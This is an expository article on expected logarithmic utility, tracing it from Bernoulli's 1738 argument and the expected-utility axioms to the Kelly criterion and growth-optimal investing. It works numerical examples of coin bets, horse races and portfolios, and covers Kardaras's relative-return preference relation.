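# Expected logarithmic utility: the axioms behind it and its link to growth-optimal investing

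## Comparing uncertain payoffs by their expected logarithm

Expected logarithmic utility ranks uncertain payoffs by the average logarithm of the amount received, weighting each possible amount by its probability. The payoff with the higher average ranks first. The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed the rule in 1738. Investors who follow it choose the policy that makes their wealth grow fastest in the long run, which gamblers and investors call the Kelly criterion.

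### States, payoffs and preferences

A state is one complete way the uncertainty may turn out, such as a coin landing heads or a ship arriving. A positive payoff assigns each state an amount of wealth above zero. This amount is the total a person owns once the state is known, not the gain or loss. With two equally likely states, the payoff (4, 1) gives 4 in the first state and 1 in the second. A sure 2.25 is the payoff (2.25, 2.25).

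A preference relation is a rule that determines, for some or all pairs of payoffs, which is at least as good as the other. If each is at least as good as the other, the person is indifferent between them. The relation is complete if it compares every pair. It is transitive if, whenever h is at least as good as g and g is at least as good as f, h is at least as good as f.

Both properties are open to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) reports that many philosophers do not think rationality requires completeness, since a person may have no view about some pairs. It also says that completeness is more compelling when the options are all of one kind, such as investment portfolios. Transitivity has a well-known practical defence. Someone who ranks B at least as high as A, C at least as high as B, and yet A strictly above C will trade A for B, B for C, and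 then C plus a little money for A, ending up with A again but less money.

A function U that assigns a number U(f) to each payoff f represents a preference relation when g is at least as good as f exactly if U(g) ≥ U(f). Only a complete and transitive relation can be represented this way, because any two numbers can be compared and their order is transitive.

### Expected utility and what it leaves open

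The standard way of producing these numbers is expected utility. One chooses a utility function u, which turns amounts of wealth into numbers, and scores a payoff by the probability-weighted average of u. If the payoff yields x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, its score is

E[u(f)] = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed which preferences have this form. They imposed four axioms on preferences over lotteries, which are lists of prizes with given probabilities. The first two axioms are completeness and transitivity.

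Under the third axiom, continuity, if B lies between a worse prize A and a better prize C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. This rules out prizes so bad that no chance of them is small enough to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people do cross the street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, and so accept a small chance of death for ten dollars, although the axiom can look wrong for such prizes.

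The fourth axiom, independence, requires that a preference between two lotteries not depend on what they have in common. Suppose a person prefers a sure 2.25 to the payoff (4, 1), and a coin flip will now determine whether they receive the option they choose or a prize of 10. They should still prefer the sure 2.25, because the prize and its probability are the same whichever option they choose.

Preferences over lotteries on a finite set of prizes satisfy the four axioms if and only if some utility function u represents them by its expected value. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, gave a proof of the theorem that a computer has checked line by line. The function u is unique up to a positive linear transformation: one may multiply it by a positive constant and add any constant, and the ranking does not change. (For the same reason the base of the logarithm never matters in what follows.)

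Beyond that, the axioms put no restriction on the shape of u. They do not even require a person to prefer more money to less. A person with u(x) = x ranks payoffs by their mean, a person with u(x) = √x is averse to risk, and both satisfy all four axioms. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, which derives probabilities as well as utilities from a person's preferences, also leaves the shape open. Kardaras (2010), in *Numéraire-Invariant Preferences in Financial Modeling*, remarks that the logarithm has no special significance in this line of work.

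### The logarithm and the geometric mean

The expected-log ranking is the case u(x) = log x: g is at least as good as f when E[log g] ≥ E[log f]. It has a convenient translation back into money. The certainty equivalent of a payoff is the sure amount c that a person judges exactly as good as the payoff. Under the expected-log ranking, c satisfies

log c = p₁ log x₁ + … + pₙ log xₙ,

and taking exponentials of both sides gives

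c = x₁^p₁ · x₂^p₂ · … · xₙ^pₙ.

The exponential of a payoff's expected logarithm is the geometric mean of its possible amounts, weighted by their probabilities. Ranking payoffs by expected logarithm is therefore the same as ranking them by geometric mean. The geometric mean is never above the ordinary mean, and the two are equal only when the payoff is the same in every state that has positive probability.

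If its two states are equally likely, the payoff (4, 1) has an ordinary mean of 2.5 and a geometric mean of √(4 · 1) = 2. A sure 2.25 therefore ranks above it, although 2.25 is less than 2.5. Changing the probabilities can reverse this ranking. If the state that pays 4 had probability 3/4, the geometric mean would be about 2.83, and the uncertain payoff would rank higher.

### Bernoulli's argument

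*Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (Bernoulli, 1954), originally published in Latin, contains Bernoulli's case for the logarithm. It is best known for its treatment of the St. Petersburg game, a coin-tossing bet with an infinite expected payoff, but it opens with a very poor man who holds a lottery ticket. The ticket yields nothing or 20,000 ducats with equal probability, so its expected payoff is 10,000 ducats. Bernoulli judged that the poor man would not be ill-advised to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would be ill-advised to refuse it at that price. If both judgments are right, the worth of the ticket depends on who holds it, and one has to average the utility of the money instead of the money itself.

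To derive the utility of wealth, Bernoulli hypothesized that a very small gain adds utility in proportion to its size and in inverse proportion to the wealth already held. He supported this by comparing two men. One has a fortune of 100,000 ducats and draws 5,000 ducats a year from it; the other has 100,000 half-ducats and draws 5,000 half-ducats. A ducat means to the first what a half-ducat means to the second, so a gain of one ducat brings the second man, who is half as rich, twice as much utility as it brings the first.

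In symbols, with wealth x and some positive constant k,

du = k dx/x.

Adding up these increments from an initial wealth w to a final wealth x gives

u(x) − u(w) = k log(x/w),

and since k and the starting point do not affect any ranking, the utility function is the logarithm. Bernoulli then obtained the geometric mean as a working rule: add each possible gain to the present fortune, take the weighted geometric mean of the totals, and subtract the present fortune. What remains is the value of the gamble.

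In one of the memoir's examples, two players own 100 ducats each and stake 50 on an even chance. Each then faces 150 or 50 ducats, with geometric mean √(50 · 150), just under 87, so a fair game costs each of them more than 13 ducats. The same stake costs a player who owns 200 ducats only a little over 6. In another example, a merchant expects cargo worth 10,000 rubles by a route on which 5 ships in 100 are lost. Insurance costs 800 rubles, well above the average loss of 500. By the logarithmic rule, the merchant should still buy it unless he owns more than about 5,043 rubles besides the cargo, while an insurer needs about 14,243 rubles to make the contract worth offering. Both sides can gain from the contract because the insurer is richer.

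These results are sensible, but the derivation largely assumes its conclusion. The equation du = k dx/x already gives the slope of a logarithm, so integrating it only recovers that function. The argument therefore depends on the assumption that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to wealth. Bernoulli called this only "highly probable" and allowed exceptions, such as a rich prisoner who owns 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom. The story of the two fortunes gives the assumption little support, because it compares the satisfaction of two different people, and utilities inferred from choices between lotteries give no basis for such comparisons.

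The ticket example does not favour the logarithm over other utility functions that give an extra ducat more value to a poor man than to a rich one. In a 1728 letter that Bernoulli printed at the end of the memoir, the Geneva mathematician Gabriel Cramer supposed that satisfaction is proportional to the square root of wealth, so that 40 million ducats give twice the satisfaction of 10 million. His function has this property too. Kardaras accordingly describes Bernoulli's choice of function as ad hoc. An axiom system would instead start with conditions on a person's choices among payoffs, without mentioning utility, and prove that only the logarithm satisfies them.

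### The logarithm among the power utilities

Cramer's square root and Bernoulli's logarithm belong to one family. Power utility has the form u(x) = x^a/a, where the exponent a is at most 1 and not 0. At a = 1 it is linear, at a = 1/2 it is the square root (times 2), and at a = −1 it is −1/x. The logarithm fills the gap at a = 0. This is not obvious, because x⁰ is a constant, but one may subtract 1/a from the utility without changing any ranking, and

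(x^a − 1)/a → log x as a → 0.

*Explaining the Characteristics of the Power (CRRA) Utility Family* (Wakker, 2008) shows how smoothly power utility approaches logarithmic utility as the exponent approaches zero. For an even chance of 50 or 10, the certainty equivalent is 23.10 at exponent 0.1, 22.36 for the logarithm and 21.65 at exponent −0.1.

Economists usually label the members of the family by their relative risk aversion, which measures how sharply utility bends:

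R(x) = −x u″(x)/u′(x).

The measure comes from *Risk aversion in the small and in the large* (Pratt, 2013; first published in 1964), which also treats risks as a proportion of total assets. For x^a/a, the first derivative is x^(a−1) and the second is (a − 1)x^(a−2), so R = 1 − a at every level of wealth. For the logarithm, the derivatives are 1/x and −1/x², so R = 1.

To avoid a fair coin toss for a tenth of their wealth, a person with logarithmic utility would give up about half of one per cent of it, a person with relative risk aversion 2 would give up one per cent, and a person with linear utility would give up nothing. Dropping the factor x from the formula for relative risk aversion gives absolute risk aversion, which for the logarithm is 1/x and so falls as wealth rises. This is why Bernoulli's richer player would give up less money to avoid the 50-ducat stake.

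In *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing*, Ziemba and MacLean list four of these functions. For the payoff (4, 1), the functions give the following values.

| Utility | Relative risk aversion | Certainty equivalent of (4, 1) | Compared with a sure 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 2.5 | (4, 1) is better |
| √x | 1/2 | 2.25 | equally good |
| log x | 1 | 2 | the sure 2.25 is better |
| −1/x | 2 | 1.6 | the sure 2.25 is better |

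All four rankings satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, yet they disagree about a single simple choice. In all four, doubling every amount doubles every certainty equivalent, so the ranking is the same in dollars as in cents. Wakker notes that this indifference to a change of unit characterises the power family, which includes the logarithm. This property rules out many utility functions, but it does not determine whether relative risk aversion should be 1/2, 1 or 2.

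### Why payoffs must be positive, and the ratio form

As x approaches zero, log x falls without limit. If we allow payoffs of zero and set log 0 = −∞, any uncertain payoff with a positive chance of zero scores −∞, however small that chance and however large the other possible amounts. Continuity then fails, because no mixture of zero and a great fortune is exactly as good as a modest sure amount. The ranking also treats (0, 1) and (0, 100) as equal, since both score −∞, although the second is clearly better.

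Bernoulli accepted the practical consequence and wrote that a man who risks his entire fortune "acts like a simpleton", whatever he might win. But he counted the capacity to earn, even by begging, as wealth, so hardly anyone can risk everything. A beggar who takes in 10 ducats a year and would not give up begging for less than 100 owns, in this sense, 100 ducats, and nobody owns nothing "unless he starves to death". In *Fact Sheet Research on Bayesian Decision Theory*, van Erp, Linger and van Gelder (2014) find a utility of minus infinity unrealistic even for the loss of all one's money, and cut the function off at the smallest sum that still matters to the person. Both approaches keep the amounts in the logarithm above zero. This makes every expected logarithm finite when there are finitely many states, but with infinitely many the average can still be infinite or undefined.

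For positive payoffs one can also divide. Since log f − log g = log(f/g), the payoff g is at least as good as f exactly when

E[log(f/g)] ≤ 0,

provided both expected logarithms are finite. Kardaras states the main representation result for the logarithm in this ratio form, which depends only on how the two payoffs compare within each state. With f = (4, 1) and g the sure 2.25, the ratios are 16/9 in the first state and 4/9 in the second. Their product is 64/81, which is less than 1, so the average of their logarithms is negative and the sure 2.25 ranks higher.

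## Why the same rule gives the fastest long-run growth

So far each payoff has been a single event. Now consider an investor who faces the same kind of bet many times and stakes the proceeds of each round in the next. Each round multiplies the investor's wealth by some factor. This is reason enough to use the logarithm, without any assumption about what money is worth to the investor.

### From products to averages

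Let W₀ be the initial wealth and let Xᵢ be the factor by which wealth changes in round i, so that a gain of 20% is a factor of 1.2. After n rounds,

Wₙ = W₀ · X₁ · X₂ · … · Xₙ.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and dividing by n turns the sum into an average:

(1/n) log(Wₙ/W₀) = (log X₁ + … + log Xₙ)/n.

Suppose the rounds are independent and the investor uses the same strategy in each, so the factors all have the same distribution. By the law of large numbers, the average of many independent draws from one distribution converges to the expected value with probability one. The right-hand side therefore converges to E[log X], which is the growth rate of the strategy.

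Suppose two investors start with equal wealth and face the same sequence of rounds, with growth rates g and h, where g is larger. As the number of rounds n increases, the logarithm of the ratio of the first investor's wealth to the second's, divided by n, converges to g − h. Since g − h is positive, the first investor eventually moves ahead and stays ahead, and the ratio grows without limit. The exceptions, such as an endless run of luck for the second investor, have a total probability of zero. The argument does not give a number of rounds by which the first investor will be ahead.

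Expected wealth, by contrast, equals W₀ · (E[X])ⁿ because the rounds are independent, so a strategy with a higher mean factor always has higher expected wealth. But the law of large numbers applies to sums, and wealth is a product, so wealth need not settle near its expected value. An investor lives through only one history, while a few very lucky histories can account for nearly all of the expected wealth.

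### Kelly's bet

In the best-known application, J. L. Kelly of Bell Labs imagined a gambler who receives baseball results over a private wire before the public does (*A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, 1956). The teams are evenly matched and the gambler can bet at even money. If the wire is always right, the gambler should stake everything each time. If it is sometimes wrong, a gambler who always stakes everything will eventually go broke, even though this policy maximizes expected wealth.

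Suppose that the wire is right 60% of the time. The gambler then faces the equivalent of an even-money coin with a 60% chance of winning. Staking a fraction f of current wealth multiplies wealth by 1 + f after a win and by 1 − f after a loss, so the growth rate is

G(f) = 0.6 log(1 + f) + 0.4 log(1 − f).

Its derivative is 0.6/(1 + f) − 0.4/(1 − f), which is zero when 0.6(1 − f) = 0.4(1 + f), or f = 0.2. The function is concave, so this is the maximum. The gambler should stake 20% of current wealth in every round, and wealth then grows at a rate of about 0.0201 per round, doubling about every 34 rounds. With a winning probability p above one half and a losing probability q = 1 − p, the same calculation gives f = p − q.

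The following table compares four stakes over 100 rounds, starting from a wealth of 1. The last column shows the result of exactly 60 wins and 40 losses.

| Stake | Growth rate | Expected wealth | Wealth after 60 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0150 | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 0.0201 | 50.5 | 7.5 |
| 40% | −0.0024 | 2,200 | 0.78 |
| 100% | −∞ | 83 million | 0 |

A gambler who stakes 40% has over forty times the expected wealth of one who stakes 20%, yet loses money if wins and losses occur exactly in proportion to their probabilities. To reach the expected 2,200, this gambler needs at least 70 wins in 100, which has a probability of about 2.5%. In the long run, the 40% gambler's wealth shrinks towards zero with probability one, even though every bet is favourable.

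For this coin, growth stops at a stake of about 39%. Ziemba and MacLean give the rule of thumb that doubling the Kelly stake reduces growth to zero, apart from any interest on the money held back. Staking too little is a milder error, since wealth still grows without limit at any stake between zero and the point where growth stops.

Wealth remains hard to predict even though its growth rate converges. Each win that turns into a loss divides the 20% gambler's wealth by 1.2/0.8 = 1.5. The number of wins in 100 rounds has a standard deviation of about 4.9, and having 4.9 fewer wins than expected divides wealth by about 7.3. The gambler then has barely more than the initial 1, whereas 4.9 more wins than expected would leave about 55.

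More generally, if a win pays B times the stake, the best fraction is (Bp − q)/B. The numerator is the expected gain per unit staked, which gamblers call the edge, so Ziemba and MacLean express the rule as edge divided by odds.

### Portfolios and races

An investor with m assets chooses the fractions b₁, …, bₘ of wealth to hold in each, which add up to 1. If asset j returns the factor Xⱼ per unit invested, the factor for the whole portfolio is b₁X₁ + … + bₘXₘ. The growth-optimal portfolio maximizes

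E[log(b₁X₁ + … + bₘXₘ)].

This applies the expected-log ranking to every payoff the investor can put together. The expression is concave in the fractions, so a portfolio that no small change can improve is the best one available.

In an example from *To Gamble, Perchance to Grow* (Whitmeyer, 2026), a safe asset returns 1 and a risky asset returns 1/2 or 4 with equal probability. If an investor puts a share α of wealth in the risky asset, wealth is multiplied by either 1 − α/2 or 1 + 3α. These two factors are equally likely, so the best share maximizes their product, 1 + 2.5α − 1.5α², which gives α = 5/6. Wealth grows a little faster with this mixture than with the risky asset alone (the geometric means are about 1.429 and 1.414), even though holding some of the safe asset lowers the mean return.

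Kelly also showed that in a race with several possible winners, if the track keeps no share of the bets and the gambler divides all wealth among the horses, the best policy is to bet on each horse in proportion to its probability of winning and ignore the posted odds. If horse s wins, wealth is multiplied by the fraction bet on it times its odds. The logarithm of this product is the logarithm of the fraction plus the logarithm of the odds, and the gambler controls only the fraction. The coin is a special case, because betting 60% on heads and 40% on tails at even money gives factors of 1.2 and 0.8, exactly as a 20% stake on heads does.

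When the track keeps a share, the odds matter and the gambler holds back some cash. Kelly noted that the best policy may still include bets with a negative expected gain. Suppose three horses have winning probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and a winning one-dollar bet returns $3, $2.40 and $3 respectively. A dollar bet on the second horse returns 96 cents on average. Kelly's procedure still puts about 37% of wealth on the first horse and 23% on the second, and keeps 40% in cash. The growth rate is about 0.095, against 0.059 for the best policy that bets only on the first horse. The bet on the second horse works as insurance because it pays when the first bet loses.

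### What Kelly, Latané, Breiman, and Algoet and Cover proved

Kelly assumed independent rounds and compared only gamblers who always divide their wealth the same way after a given signal. Among these, the one with the highest expected logarithm of wealth eventually gets ahead of any other and stays ahead, with probability one. He left open whether a policy that changes over time or reacts to past results could do better. He explained that the logarithm "is additive in repeated bets", so the law of large numbers applies to it, and he denied that it had anything to do with the value the gambler attaches to money. He also argued that a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week, but not reinvest his winnings, should instead maximize the expected gain on each bet, because his gains add rather than multiply.

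The economist Henry Latané reached the same criterion by studying portfolio management. His dissertation, *Rational Decision Making in Portfolio Management* (Latané, 1957), which led to a 1959 article, assumes that a manager faces the same set of possible returns every year and reinvests everything. It shows that the portfolio with the highest geometric mean return will be worth more than any other specified portfolio with a probability that approaches 1 as the years pass. This result is weaker than Kelly's because it concerns the probability of being ahead at a given late date and does not establish that the lead lasts.

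In one of his illustrations, a gambler must bet all wealth on one colour at each toss of a fair coin. Blue multiplies wealth by 2.25 or 0.50 and has the highest mean, 1.375. Green multiplies it by 1.75 or 0.75. Its mean is lower, at 1.25, but its geometric mean is about 1.15, compared with 1.06 for blue. After 100 tosses, a gambler who always chose green has about a 99% chance of being ahead of one who always chose blue.

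In *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961), the mathematician Leo Breiman answered much of what Kelly had left open. He kept the assumption of independent repetitions of one game with finitely many outcomes, but let the rival use any strategy, including one that reacts to everything that has happened so far. He showed that the ratio of the rival's wealth to the log-optimal gambler's converges, with probability one, to a finite limit whose expected value is at most 1.

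Whether the log-optimal gambler's lead over a rival becomes infinite depends on how far the expected logarithm of the rival's bets falls below the maximum. Breiman added up these shortfalls over all rounds and proved that, against a rival who never risks losing everything, the lead becomes infinite exactly when the sum is infinite. A gambler who stakes 10% for ever on the 60% coin falls short by about 0.005 per round, so the sum is infinite and so is the log-optimal gambler's eventual lead. A gambler who stakes 10% for the first 100 rounds and 20% from then on has a total shortfall of only about 0.51. The ratio of the two gamblers' wealths is fixed from round 100, so if this gambler is ahead at that point, which has a probability of about 30%, they stay ahead for ever. The claim that the log-optimal strategy beats every other strategy is therefore true only of strategies whose total shortfall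 is infinite.

Breiman also showed that, as a wealth target becomes more distant, the rival's expected delay in reaching it approaches the total shortfall divided by the maximum growth rate. The delay approaches about 25 rounds for the gambler with the cautious start and grows without limit for one who always stakes 10%. Multiplying wealth by a thousand takes roughly 350 rounds on average with a 20% stake and roughly 460 with a 10% stake. The theorem excludes games in which the logarithms of all the possible factors are whole multiples of one number, but it covers the 60% coin.

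The log-optimal strategy may not be the fastest way to reach a nearby target, but Breiman showed that its expected time to reach a target exceeds that of any other strategy by less than a constant, which is the same for all targets. He could not find the fastest strategy for a fixed target, but he conjectured that the gambler should bet log-optimally until wealth passes a certain point, and then stake just enough for the next win to reach the target.

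He had more success with a fixed number of tosses, where the aim is to maximize the probability of finishing above a target amount. The best strategy differs from the log-optimal one, but the largest difference between their probabilities of success, over all targets, shrinks to zero as the number of tosses grows.

Real returns are hardly ever independent draws from one distribution. Algoet and Cover (1988), in *Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment*, dropped the assumption that they are and allowed any pattern of dependence. In each period, their investor chooses the portfolio that maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, given everything known at that time. They proved that no rival with the same information can exceed this investor's wealth by a factor that keeps growing exponentially. The proof uses the fact that the expected ratio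 of the rival's wealth to the log-optimal investor's never exceeds its initial value of 1.

They also used this fact to limit the probability that the rival ever gets far ahead. If both begin with the same wealth, the probability that the rival is ever ahead by a factor of λ or more is at most 1/λ, so the chance of the rival ever being ten times as rich is at most one in ten. Under this bound, a rival can still be slightly ahead most of the time and, with a small probability, fall far behind.

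A fixed growth rate requires some regularity in the market, so Algoet and Cover assumed for this result that returns are stationary and ergodic. This means that their statistical pattern does not change over time and that averages over a single long history settle at the expected values. The log-optimal investor's growth rate is then constant and equals the highest expected log return available to someone who knows the infinite past. An investor who uses only the last k periods grows no faster, and the difference vanishes as k increases.

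These theorems assume that the probabilities are known. In Algoet and Cover's model, the investor must know how future returns depend on past ones, and pays no trading costs. An investor who overestimates the edge on a coin may bet the 40% stake in the table above, believing it to be optimal.

### Why the investor can decide one period at a time

It may seem surprising that Algoet and Cover's investor looks only one period ahead. If this year's returns carry information about next year's, a careful investor might be expected to take that into account now. For the logarithm there is no need, as the final wealth after T periods shows:

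log W_T = log W₀ + log X₁ + … + log X_T.

The fractions chosen in period t affect only the term log X_t. They change the amount of money available later, but each later factor depends on how the investor divides that money, not on the amount. The investor therefore maximizes the expected sum by maximizing the expected value of each term, given what is known at the time. This holds for any pattern of dependence among returns, provided today's choice does not change the returns or portfolios available tomorrow. Ziemba and MacLean credit the result to Hakansson (1971).

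With power utility the terms do not separate. The utility of final wealth is

W_T^a/a = (W₀^a/a) · X₁^a · … · X_T^a,

and a product has to be averaged as a whole. If the returns are independent, the expected value of the product is the product of the expected values, each period contributes its own factor, and the investor can again decide one period at a time. If they are dependent, good or bad prospects for later periods go together with particular outcomes today and change the weight that those outcomes should receive.

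A two-period example shows the difference. In the first period, the investor bets on the 60% coin. In the second, the investor makes no choice, and wealth doubles if the bet lost and stays the same if it won. With starting wealth of 1 and a stake of f, final wealth is 1 + f after a win and 2(1 − f) after a loss. The best stakes are as follows.

| Utility | Stake if only the first period counts | Stake with the second period |
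|---|---|---|
| √x | 38.5% | 5.9% |
| log x | 20% | 20% |
| −1/x | 10.1% | 26.8% |

The doubling adds the constant 0.4 log 2 to the expected logarithm, so it doesn't affect the best stake. It does change the best stake for the other two investors, in opposite directions. The investor with utility −1/x mainly fears ending up poor, and stakes more because the doubling cushions a loss. The investor with square-root utility cares more about a large total, and stakes less to have more money in the state where it will double.

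### How long the long run is

These limit theorems don't give the number of rounds an investor must wait, but for the coin it can be calculated directly. If one gambler stakes 20% and another stakes 10% on the same tosses, each win multiplies the ratio of the first gambler's wealth to the second's by 1.2/1.1, and each loss multiplies it by 0.8/0.9. A loss therefore lowers the ratio by a larger factor than a win raises it, so the 20% gambler leads only if more than about 57.5% of the tosses are wins. On average 60% are, so slightly bad luck can put this gambler behind.

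The 20% gambler leads with a probability of 60% after the first toss, about 70% after 100 tosses and about 94% after 1,000. If exactly 600 of the 1,000 tosses are wins, the lead is more than 160-fold. After 10,000 tosses, the chance of being behind is about one in five million.

The waiting time depends on the difference between the growth rates and on the standard deviation, per round, of the difference between the logarithms of the two factors. The number of rounds needed for a given probability of leading is roughly proportional to the square of the ratio of this standard deviation to the difference in growth rates. The 20% gambler needs about 1,050 rounds to have a 95% probability of leading the 10% gambler. Against a rival who stakes 15%, the 20% gambler needs about 4,200, because halving the distance between the stakes cuts the difference in growth rates to about a quarter but the standard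 deviation only to about a half.

The wait is far longer when the edge is small. Ziemba and MacLean approximate a skilled card counter's blackjack bets as even-money coin tosses with a 51% chance of winning, for which the Kelly stake is 2%. The counter has to play about 108,000 hands to be ahead of a player who stakes 1%, again with a probability of 95%. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* reports a similar pattern for investments. The log-optimal strategy can come close to dominating its rivals within a moderate number of plays when risk is low, but the wait can be very long for risky business ventures and speculative holdings in a few small stocks.

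## Comparing payoffs by expected relative return

The expected ratio of two investors' wealths, which Algoet and Cover used in their proof, can also define a preference relation. Under the relative-return relation, g is at least as good as f when

E[f/g] ≤ 1.

The ratio f/g is the payoff f measured in units of g, so the condition means that the expected return of f in these units is at most zero. Kardaras builds his theory on this relation, then adds a requirement of transitivity to reach the expected logarithm.

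Most of what follows uses a market with two equally likely states. One unit of wealth pays (1, 1) if held in cash and (2, 1/2) if invested in a stock. The investor may divide the money between them, and putting half in each pays (1.5, 0.75). Each entry in the table is the expected ratio of the row's payoff to the column's payoff.

| | In units of cash | In units of the stock | In units of the half-and-half mix |
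|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Stock | 1.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Half-and-half mix | 1.125 | 1.125 | 1 |

The stock has an expected return of 25% in units of cash, and cash has an expected return of 25% in units of the stock, so neither is at least as good as the other. Their expected logarithms are both zero, since log 2 + log 1/2 = 0. The mix is at least as good as both, and its expected logarithm is ½ log(1.5 · 0.75), or about 0.059.

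### The ratio as a condition for the best payoff

The relation comes from asking when a payoff has the highest expected logarithm in a convex set, that is, a set that contains every mixture of any two of its members. Suppose that g is the best payoff in such a set and f is any other member. Moving a share t of wealth from g to f gives the payoff (1 − t)g + tf, which also belongs to the set. Divided by g, it equals 1 + t(f/g − 1). Since g is the best payoff,

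E[log(1 + t(f/g − 1))] ≤ 0

for every t between 0 and 1. Now divide by t and let t shrink to zero. For any fixed number y, log(1 + ty)/t tends to y, so the inequality becomes E[f/g − 1] ≤ 0, which is the same as E[f/g] ≤ 1.

With finitely many states, one can take this limit state by state, but with infinitely many the step needs justification. *The numeraire e-variable and reverse information projection* (Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf, 2024), a paper on statistical testing, provides it. For t below 1/2, the quantity inside the expectation, divided by t, is at least −2 log 2. Because this bound is the same for every such t and every state, the inequality still holds in the limit.

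The converse needs only the inequality log x ≤ x − 1, which holds for every positive x, with equality only at x = 1. If E[f/g] ≤ 1 for every f in the set, then

E[log(f/g)] ≤ E[f/g] − 1 ≤ 0,

so no f has a higher expected logarithm than g. This half of the argument does not use convexity. The first half does, and it fails without it: an investor who must hold either cash or the stock outright has two payoffs with equally high expected logarithms, and neither passes the ratio test against the other.

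The derivation also shows that the expected relative return E[f/g] − 1 is the rate at which the growth rate changes when the investor starts to move wealth from g into f. For someone who holds only cash, each of the first few per cent of wealth moved into the stock adds about 0.0025 to the growth rate, matching the 25% in the table. At the half-and-half mix the rate of change is zero. Karatzas and Kardaras (2008) make the same observation in *The numéraire portfolio in semimartingale financial models* for markets in which prices move continuously or jump.

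### Which pairs the relation ranks

If g is at least as good as f and the two differ with positive probability, then f is strictly worse. The inequality log x ≤ x − 1 is strict wherever x is not 1, so E[log(f/g)] < 0, whereas E[g/f] ≤ 1 would require E[log(f/g)] ≥ 0. Cash is strictly worse than the mix even though its expected return in units of the mix is exactly zero, because the mix has an expected return of 12.5% in units of cash. Kardaras's statement that f is strictly worse exactly when its expected relative return is below zero is therefore too narrow. A later example in the same article correctly treats a pair of this kind as strictly ranked.

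The relation therefore never leaves a person indifferent between two different payoffs, but it leaves many pairs unranked. When compared with a sure 1, a payoff is no better if its ordinary mean is at most 1, and at least as good if its harmonic mean, the reciprocal of the average reciprocal, is at least 1. Otherwise the relation doesn't rank them. The stock has an ordinary mean of 1.25 and a harmonic mean of 0.8, so the relation doesn't rank it against the sure 1. The geometric mean always lies between the other two, which is why the expected-log ranking agrees with the relation wherever the relation ranks a pair, and also ranks the pairs that the relation doesn't.

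Expected logarithm can rank two payoffs that expected relative return leaves unranked. For example, expected logarithm ranks a sure 2.25 above the payoff (4, 1). But dividing (4, 1) by the sure amount gives an average of 10/9, and dividing the sure amount by (4, 1) gives an average of about 1.41. Both averages exceed 1, so expected relative return doesn't favor either payoff.

Kardaras explains these omissions by reading each comparison as a choice from a larger set. Calling g at least as good as f means that g is the best of all mixtures of the two. This follows from the definition, because a mixture with share a in f has expected value aE[f/g] + 1 − a in units of g, which is at most 1 for every a between 0 and 1 exactly when E[f/g] ≤ 1. Someone offered both cash and the stock would hold some of each, so neither alone is the best mixture. Someone offered a sure 2.25 and (4, 1) would put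 about 26% of the money into (4, 1), which raises the geometric mean from 2.25 to about 2.28.

On this reading, incompleteness is not a problem for an investor who can divide the money, because some mixture of any two payoffs is at least as good as every other mixture of them. It is a limitation when the options are indivisible. If a person must take either the sure 2.25 or the whole of (4, 1), the relation does not rank the two options, but the expected logarithm does.

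Under this relation, the payoffs no better than h form a convex set, because if neither f nor f′ has a positive expected return in units of h, no mixture of them has one either. Kardaras makes this convexity one of his axioms. Under the expected-log ranking, the set is usually not convex. For example, cash and the stock are each no better than cash, but their mix is better.

### Why transitivity fails but cycles are impossible

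The payoffs (1.9, 0.1), (1, 1) and (2/3, 2), a slight variation on Kardaras's example that keeps every amount positive, show that this comparison is not transitive. The sure payoff (1, 1) is at least as good as (1.9, 0.1), whose mean is 1. The payoff (2/3, 2) is at least as good as (1, 1), because the average of 3/2 and 1/2 is also 1. But (2/3, 2) is not at least as good as (1.9, 0.1), because the average of 1.9/(2/3) and 0.1/2 is 1.45, which is above 1.

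Considering mixtures of the payoffs explains this. Adding the payoff (1.9, 0.1) to a holding of (1, 1) brings no benefit, but it helps someone who holds (2/3, 2), because it pays well in the state where that holding pays little. Moving about 26% of wealth into it raises the geometric mean from about 1.15 to about 1.22. Each of the three comparisons involves a different set of mixtures, so the best choices in the first two need not determine the best choice in the third.

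The preference does not reverse, however. In units of (1.9, 0.1), the payoff (2/3, 2) has an average of more than 10, so the first payoff is not at least as good as the third. The relation simply leaves the pair unranked. More generally, it can never run in a circle. Suppose that f₁ is at least as good as f₀, f₂ at least as good as f₁, and so on until fₙ, which is f₀ again. Write φᵢ = fᵢ₋₁/fᵢ for the ratio at step i. Each ratio satisfies E[φᵢ] ≤ 1, and in every state the ratios multiply to 1, because each payoff appears once above and once below the line. The logarithms of the ratios therefore add up to zero. But

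E[log φᵢ] ≤ E[φᵢ] − 1 ≤ 0,

so a sum of n numbers, none of them positive, equals zero. Every one of them must be zero, and this is possible only if every φᵢ is 1. All the payoffs in the circle are the same payoff.

The losing cycle of trades described earlier is therefore impossible. If a person trades a payoff only for a different one that is at least as good under this relation, every trade raises the expected logarithm, so they can't return to the payoff they started with.

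Adding the same amount to both payoffs can reverse a comparison. In another of Kardaras's examples, (1/2, 3/2) is strictly better than (1/4, 9/4). An extra unit of wealth in both states changes the payoffs to (3/2, 5/2) and (5/4, 13/4), and the second is then better. The ranking by expected logarithm reverses too. Since payoffs are total wealth, this is the ordinary effect of being richer, because the poor outcome in the first state matters less to someone who has an extra unit.

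### When a best payoff exists

Kardaras proves that every nonempty, convex, closed and bounded set of payoffs contains exactly one payoff that is at least as good as all the others, so the relation can be used to choose from any such set. The theorem also covers payoffs that are zero in some states, with the convention that 0/0 counts as 1 and a positive number divided by zero as infinite.

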